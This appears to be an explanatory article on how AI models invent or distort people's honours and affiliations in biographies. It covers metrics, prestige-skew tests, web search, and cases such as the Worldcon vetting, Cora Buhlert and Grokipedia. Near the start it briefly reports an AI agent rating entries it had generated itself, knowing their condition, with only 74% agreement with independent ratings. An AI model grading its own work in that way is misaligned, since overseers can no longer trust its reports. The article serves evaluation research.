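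Even an accurate judge can distort an error rate when most claims are true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and a judge catches 88 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 true ones. It would flag 88 + 45 = 133 claims, a third more than the actual number of errors. To correct for this, people could check every flagged claim and a random sample of the claims that the judge passed.

Judges should also not know which model or settings produced a text. In a later experiment, Renze discarded one set of ratings because the AI agent that made them had also generated the entries and knew which condition each belonged to. An independent rating of the same entries matched only 74% of the agent's verdicts.

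Agreement between judges is weaker evidence when nearly every entry gets the same verdict. Two other models re-rated samples of 60 of Renze's original entries and agreed with the first audit 95% and 98% of the time on whether the record supported a scene. Nearly every scene failed, so a judge that failed every entry would have agreed almost as often. Agreement on the full four-way verdict was lower, at 63% and 82%. Models can also share false beliefs, so a judge should check honours against a list of winners rather than rely on memory.

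### Four measures

Once every claim has a verdict, four numbers describe most of what matters:

- False share = false claims / all claims with a true or false verdict
- False claims per person = false claims / people asked about
- Abstention rate = people the model declined to describe / people asked about
- Omission rate = notable true items left out / all notable true items

The first two resemble errors per answer given and errors per question asked, except that one biography can contain several false claims.

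In this made-up comparison, researchers ask two models about the same 100 people, who have 500 notable honours and affiliations between them. Every true claim in the answers refers to a different honour or affiliation.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People the model declined to describe | 5 | 40 |
| Claims about honours and affiliations | 380 | 150 |
| False claims | 76 | 30 |
| **False share** | 20% | 20% |
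| **False claims per person** | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| **Abstention rate** | 5% | 40% |
| **Omission rate** | 39% | 76% |

A fifth of each model's claims are false, so a reader has equal reason to trust a claim from either one. But that share alone doesn't show that Model A makes more than twice as many false claims about these people, or that it also reports far more of their real achievements.

Like errors per answer given, one of the hallucination rates in *KGHaluBench* excludes abstentions from the denominator. A study should publish its counts so that readers can calculate the rate with or without abstentions.

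Counting omissions requires a definition of "notable". A 200-word biography can't include every item on a long CV, and a model shouldn't lose points for leaving out a travel grant. Researchers could ask each person, or a colleague in the same field, to choose the five most important items in advance. They should also decide whether a refusal to write about someone counts as five omissions, as it does for Model B.

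A study should report honours separately from affiliations, and additions separately from substitutions. The clearest measure of invented honours is the share of people with no honours whose generated biographies include at least one. A combined score could hide invented honours, since most of the claims in a biography may be about jobs and degrees.

### A test for prestige skew

These measures don't show whether errors make people look more distinguished. A test of that can use substitutions of one institution for another.

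Suppose a study finds 90 such substitutions, and in 58 of them the false institution ranks higher than the true one. The *z-score* measures how far this is from the expected number, in standard deviations:

z = (observed − expected) / √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here *n* is the number of substitutions and *p* is the share that should go upwards if there is no skew. With an even split, *p* is 0.5 and the expected number is 45:

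z = (58 − 45) / √(90 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 13 / 4.74 = 2.74

Chance would produce a difference this large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. This looks like a prestige skew.

But an even split is often the wrong comparison, because random errors tend to move graduates of lower-ranked universities to higher-ranked ones. Researchers can estimate *p* from comparable peers. For Marchbanks, they could look up where 50 British historians of about her age earned their doctorates, exclude those from Leeds, and calculate what share of the rest came from universities ranked above it. They would repeat this for each substitution and average the results.

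If the average is 60%, the expected number of upward errors is 54:

z = (58 − 54) / √(90 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 4 / 4.65 = 0.86

Chance would produce a difference this large about 39% of the time, so the same 58 errors no longer provide evidence of skew.

The 58 upward errors out of 90 don't rule out an upward skew either, because the model's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 74%. Reliably detecting a small skew, such as 65% against an expected 60%, would take roughly 740 substitutions. These would need to come from biographies of different people, because ten biographies that all give Marchbanks a Cambridge doctorate are not ten independent errors.

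The result also depends on who ranks the institutions. *Prestige over merit* (2025) classed an American university as prestigious if it was an R1 institution, the top research category in a standard American classification. Foreign universities had to be in the top 100 of the QS World University Rankings. Of 8,000 academic profiles that a model generated for the study, 7,913 listed doctorates from prestigious universities. This division is too broad to catch many of the errors that matter here. Penn State and Harvard are both R1 institutions, so Bernoff's false Harvard degree would count as no change.

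A numbered ranking would separate Penn State from Harvard, but it would also count a move from 42nd place to 40th as an upgrade. Researchers could treat universities within, say, 20 places of each other as equal. They would also have to choose between general and single-subject rankings, which can place a university like Carnegie Mellon differently. A current ranking may be a poor guide to how people saw a university when someone graduated in 1985.

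Awards are harder to rank because no standard list covers them all. Prize money is a poor guide, since election to a learned society may carry great prestige and no money. The number of winners per year is also a poor guide, because it doesn't show how many people were eligible. It would be better to show specialists pairs of awards from their own field and ask which is more prestigious, without telling them which one the subject of the biography really won. Researchers should choose the ranking before collecting any biographies, then check whether a different reasonable ranking changes the result.

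Any invented prize makes a person who has none look more accomplished, so these cases need a different comparison. Researchers could compare the invented prizes with those that similar people have won. If a quarter of the prizes held by British historians at Marchbanks's career stage are major national awards, but three-quarters of the prizes a model invents for such historians are, the invented prizes are more prestigious than the historians' careers would predict.

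## Does web search stop the errors?

Web search prevents some invented honours. A chatbot that opens Marchbanks's staff page can read that her doctorate is from Leeds and doesn't have to guess. But search also allows a new kind of error, where the chatbot cites a real web page for an honour the person never received.

### What search changes

A chatbot with search first has to decide whether to search. It then has to pick the right person, since a search for a name can return pages about a namesake. It also has to pick the right page, since an old conference programme may list a post that Marchbanks has left. Then it has to work out how each honour on the page relates to her. Suppose a University of Hull news page reports that Marchbanks congratulated a colleague on winning a Philip Leverhulme Prize. If the model overlooks the colleague, it will credit Marchbanks with a prize she never won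 and cite the university as its source.

Honours are especially prone to this because people often have ties to prizes they haven't won, as judges, presenters, reporters or supervisors of the winners. Search also can't supply a fact that nobody has published, so a model that finds nothing about Marchbanks's prizes can still extrapolate one.

According to OpenAI, browsing cut the share of false claims in gpt-5-thinking's biographies from 3.7% to 1.0%. If each biography made 40 claims and errors were independent, about a third of those written with browsing would still contain a false claim, compared with 78% of those written without it.

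Web search probably helps less for someone like Marchbanks. FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, so a search can find the same page the checker uses, but Marchbanks has no Wikipedia page. Even in the 2023 test, the score of PerplexityAI, which could search the web, halved for the most obscure people.

### ChatGPT at the Seattle Worldcon

Worldcon is an annual science fiction convention whose members vote for the Hugo Awards. More than 1,300 people applied to speak on panels at the 2025 convention in Seattle. In Seattle Worldcon 2025's *Statement From Worldcon Chair* (30 April 2025), Kathy Bond wrote that volunteers had used ChatGPT to vet potential speakers. An ordinary web search could take 10 to 30 minutes per person, and Bond said ChatGPT had saved hundreds of hours. Volunteers reviewed its output because they knew that generative AI can be unreliable, and an expert who examined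 the process also cautioned that it might return false results.

Many members objected to the possible errors and to the use of a model trained on writers' work without permission. Gizmodo reported that three people resigned, including two Hugo administrators, and that Yoon Ha Lee withdrew his novel *Moonstorm* from an award for young adult fiction.

Bond and SunnyJim Morgan, the head of programming, gave more detail in Seattle Worldcon 2025's *May 6th Statement From Chair and Program Division Head*. Thirty volunteers, each responsible for a subject area, chose the speakers they wanted. A vetting team then put the chosen names into ChatGPT and asked for links to anything that might disqualify them. Morgan wrote that people read the linked pages before making any decision. The process disqualified fewer than five people, and the organisers had not yet sent any rejections on that basis. They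 apologised and promised to repeat the vetting without generative AI. A week later, in Seattle Worldcon 2025's *Message From the Chair*, they reported that they had invited two people to do this and needed at least three more.

Morgan also published the prompt, to which the volunteers added only names. It was a request for ChatGPT to evaluate each person on a list for scandals, such as harassment or fraud, and to provide sources. It described the people as typically authors, editors, performers or artists in science fiction and fantasy, and named File 770, a science fiction news site, as a source to include.

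Cora Buhlert, a German science fiction writer, ran the same prompt on herself and published the answer in *Robot Hallucinations*. ChatGPT correctly found no scandals, but it also added a career summary that the prompt hadn't asked for, citing File 770 repeatedly. The summary linked her to two German prizes, the Kurd Laßwitz Preis and the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis, though she had never won or been nominated for either. It also left out the Hugo she won in 2022.

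Buhlert took the answer to mean that she had received the two prizes. ChatGPT actually wrote that she had "contributed to various publications and anthologies" and gave the prizes as examples, as if they were books. Whether this counts as an invented honour depends on how the sentence is read, but someone skimming it could easily conclude that she had won them.

Buhlert did have a real connection to both prizes, because she had sometimes translated the titles of nominated and winning works for File 770's posts about the prizes. The table compares her real ties with ChatGPT's version.

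| Real tie | ChatGPT's version |
|---|---|
| Translated titles for File 770's posts about two prizes | "Contributed to" the prizes |
| Guest on *The Dickheads Podcast* | Co-host |
| Guest on *Postcards from a Dying World* | Producer of her own show |
| Attended the Los Amigos convention as a fan | "Shared her experiences and insights" there |

The translations may explain why ChatGPT falsely linked Buhlert to the prizes. If File 770's posts thanked her by name, a search for her on that site could have returned a page that mentioned a prize many times and her role only once. Writers usually appear on such pages as winners or nominees, so ChatGPT could have turned a translator's credit into something closer to an honour. This is an inference, because Buhlert's account doesn't show which File 770 pages ChatGPT read. It is more plausible because ChatGPT also gave her the wrong role in two podcasts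 she had appeared on.

Other people had different problems with the prompt. Buhlert reports that ChatGPT confused one Hugo finalist with a Romanian sexual abuser who had the same surname, and another with a popular actor. A commenter on her post, who is not a writer, got an answer about an author who had not been paid for several novelisations. The cited page was about Alan Dean Foster, whose name is nothing like the commenter's. The novelist John Scalzi, who is much better known, commented that his result was mostly accurate, and noted that there is a great deal about him online, much of which he writes himself.

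These are a few results that people chose to share, and the organisers didn't publish the answers they received. A false prize probably had little effect on who spoke at the convention, because the volunteers chose speakers before they used ChatGPT. But their checks were poorly suited to catching a false prize, because the volunteers were looking for misconduct.

### Google's summary of Harry Shearer

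In May 2025 the American actor Harry Shearer sent the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus a biography of himself from Google's AI Overviews, which appear above ordinary search results. Marcus reports in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* that the biography described Shearer as British, linked him to the film *Jaws*, in which he had no part, and named his character in *This Is Spinal Tap* as David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. None of these errors concerns an honour or affiliation, but the biography also omitted Shearer's Emmy and Grammy record. Shearer is far more famous than Marchbanks, so a shortage of information can't explain the mistakes.

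Marcus compares a model's output to a form with blanks for a person's nationality, profession and best-known work. He argues that the model fills them with words that often occur together. Many entertainers are British, so "British" often appears near words such as "actor" and "comedian", and the model used it for Shearer. This process is much like extrapolation.

The explanation fits an answer from memory better than a summary based on search results. Marcus doesn't show which pages Google retrieved, so the model may have copied a faulty page or misread the right one. Many entertainers are also American, so the pattern he describes doesn't explain why the model chose "British". It explains even less about David Stanhill, a name that neither Marcus nor Shearer could connect to the film.

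Spinal Tap is a fictional British band, so the model may have given the actor the character's nationality. This is also a guess, but such an error would resemble those about Buhlert's podcasts, in which the model misstated a real connection.

Marcus is more convincing when he points out that almost all the correct information was on Shearer's Wikipedia page. A search engine could easily have found it, but the summary was still wrong.

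### What have researchers measured?

In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested three things a user can change when asking a model to recommend experts. They used their benchmark, LLMScholarBench, to ask 22 models for lists of physicists. Some requests specified a field, decade or level of seniority, and others were for scientists similar to a named person.

| Change | Models tested | Effect on accuracy |
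|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | All 22 | Small improvement for most models |
| Asking for a particular mix of people | All 22 | Often lower, especially for lists of only women, only Black scientists or only rarely cited ones |
| Web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro | No loss, and sometimes a modest gain |

Accuracy here means the share of recommended names that match a real author in the records of the American Physical Society. If several physicists shared a name, a match with any of them counted. Crediting a real physicist with a false medal would not lower a model's score, so the modest gain from search is little evidence about honours. Search also had limited room to improve accuracy, because about 90% of the names from the Gemini models were already real without it.

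Search also reduced the number of usable lists Gemini 2.5 Flash produced and made the recommended scientists less diverse in perceived gender and ethnicity. Espín-Noboa and Méndez ran the search tests in October 2025, so their results don't cover the newest models.

They also found that the models were better at naming a real physicist than at naming one with the requested field or seniority. This is more relevant to biographies, because career details, which include honours, are evidently harder to get right than the name of a real physicist. Requests for scientists similar to a named person gave the least accurate names, followed by requests for early-career scientists.

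Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 43 models and six disciplines in a follow-up with the same main title, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, but did not test search as a separate measure. They sent 928,800 queries that varied the language, the country, and whether the user was a student or a recruiter. Language and role made almost no difference. Country mattered more, and the lists were less accurate for South Africa and highly accurate for Japan.

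Every request in the follow-up asked for each scholar's current affiliations and a web address as a source. The team scored whether the person existed and had the right field, seniority and country, but not whether the affiliations were correct. Comparing the affiliations with staff pages would give an error rate, at least for the people that models recommend.

Nobody appears to have published a 2026 error rate for honours or affiliations in biographies written with web search. The other evidence on recent models comes from small tests, including one in which journalists examined which sources a chatbot used.

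### False biographies as sources

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. The British historian Sir Richard Evans soon looked up his entry. The Guardian reported that it gave the wrong doctoral supervisor and included a false claim that he had succeeded David Cannadine as Regius Professor of History at Cambridge. Evans did hold that chair from 2008 to 2016, according to the British Academy. These false details are harder to notice than an invented professorship because they are attached to a real degree and a real post.

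The Guardian later asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, some of them about Evans's life. The model cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. Digitec reports that some of the details about Evans from Grokipedia were demonstrably false, and that the model sometimes used it in preference to established encyclopedias. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia's content also appeared in Claude's answers. One AI's mistakes can reach another's answers this way, though nine citations in a small set of questions chosen by journalists don't show how often it happens.

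Another such source, besides Grokipedia, is LLMpedia, a research project that publishes articles models write from memory. Its article *Richard Evans (historian)*, written by GPT-5-mini, gives his college as Jesus College, Cambridge. The British Academy lists Jesus College and St Antony's College, both at Oxford. The substitution is easy to make because both universities have a Jesus College and Evans later taught at Cambridge. The article carries a warning about hallucinations, but a chatbot that retrieved only the line about his education could repeat the error without the warning.

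AI-written pages can also help. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) judged the site unreliable but good at finding obscure details online. For a moderately known person, those details could include a real prize that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

Some published affiliations belong to people who don't exist. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes research on names that models often give to fictional experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The researchers found 1,655 records under such names on Zenodo, a repository run by CERN. The records had false publication dates and cited journals that don't exist. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index work under these names without checking that the authors are real.

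A chatbot that searched for a real researcher called Elena Vasquez might attribute the invented papers to her. The invented papers could also distort future measurements. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues use a 2025 collection of Semantic Scholar data to decide whether a scholar exists, and a later collection might include some of these names.

Published errors can also reach a model through its training. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a large audit of nonexistent citations in research papers, points out that models often train on the same open-access papers. Later models could learn these errors and repeat them even with search switched off.

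Corrections can spread in the same way. Soon after Buhlert published her post, a reader reported that ChatGPT no longer made the false claims about her and was using the post as a source. Buhlert replied that the answers seemed to vary with the person asking, so the post may not have fixed the problem for everyone. Full Fact found that several chatbots repeated false claims about wars, faked images and the royal family after it had published articles about those claims. For a correction to work, it has to appear in the search results, and the model has to use it over the pages that contain the error.

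### What can readers and subjects do?

A reader can check an honour in a chatbot's biography by opening the cited page and looking for a sentence stating that this person received it. A page that mentions both the person and the prize is not enough, as Buhlert's case shows. According to the audit of nonexistent citations, real sources cited for claims they don't contain are more common than invented sources and harder to detect. If the page doesn't settle the matter, the award body's list of winners often will.

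It also helps to give the chatbot the person's employer as well as their field. The Worldcon volunteers gave a general description of science fiction professionals, and the chatbot still confused a finalist with an actor. But a fuller description won't stop the chatbot from misreading a page about the right person. Agreement between two websites is reassuring only if neither copied the other and they didn't both copy the same AI-written article.

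For anything important, the reader should also visit the person's own website. Buhlert notes that an ordinary Google search would have brought up hers, along with news reports of her Hugo. Checking only the claims in ChatGPT's answer would not have shown that it left out the award.

Marchbanks can make errors about herself less likely by keeping a public page that lists her degrees, posts and honours, with dates and her exact role in each. "Judge, 2022" beside a prize's name is harder to misread than the name alone. Scalzi had written much of the available material himself and got a mostly accurate result, which is weak evidence that such a page works. But he suspected that his material had biased the answer in his favour, so a reader can't treat such a page as independent evidence.

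If a website has already published a false honour, the person named can ask the site for a correction and post one of her own. The correction should state what is true as well as what is false. "I have never won the Leverhulme Prize" puts her name next to the prize on another page, and a summary of that page could omit the word "never". Adding "My doctorate is from Leeds, and I have not received any prizes or fellowships" gives a chatbot facts to use instead.
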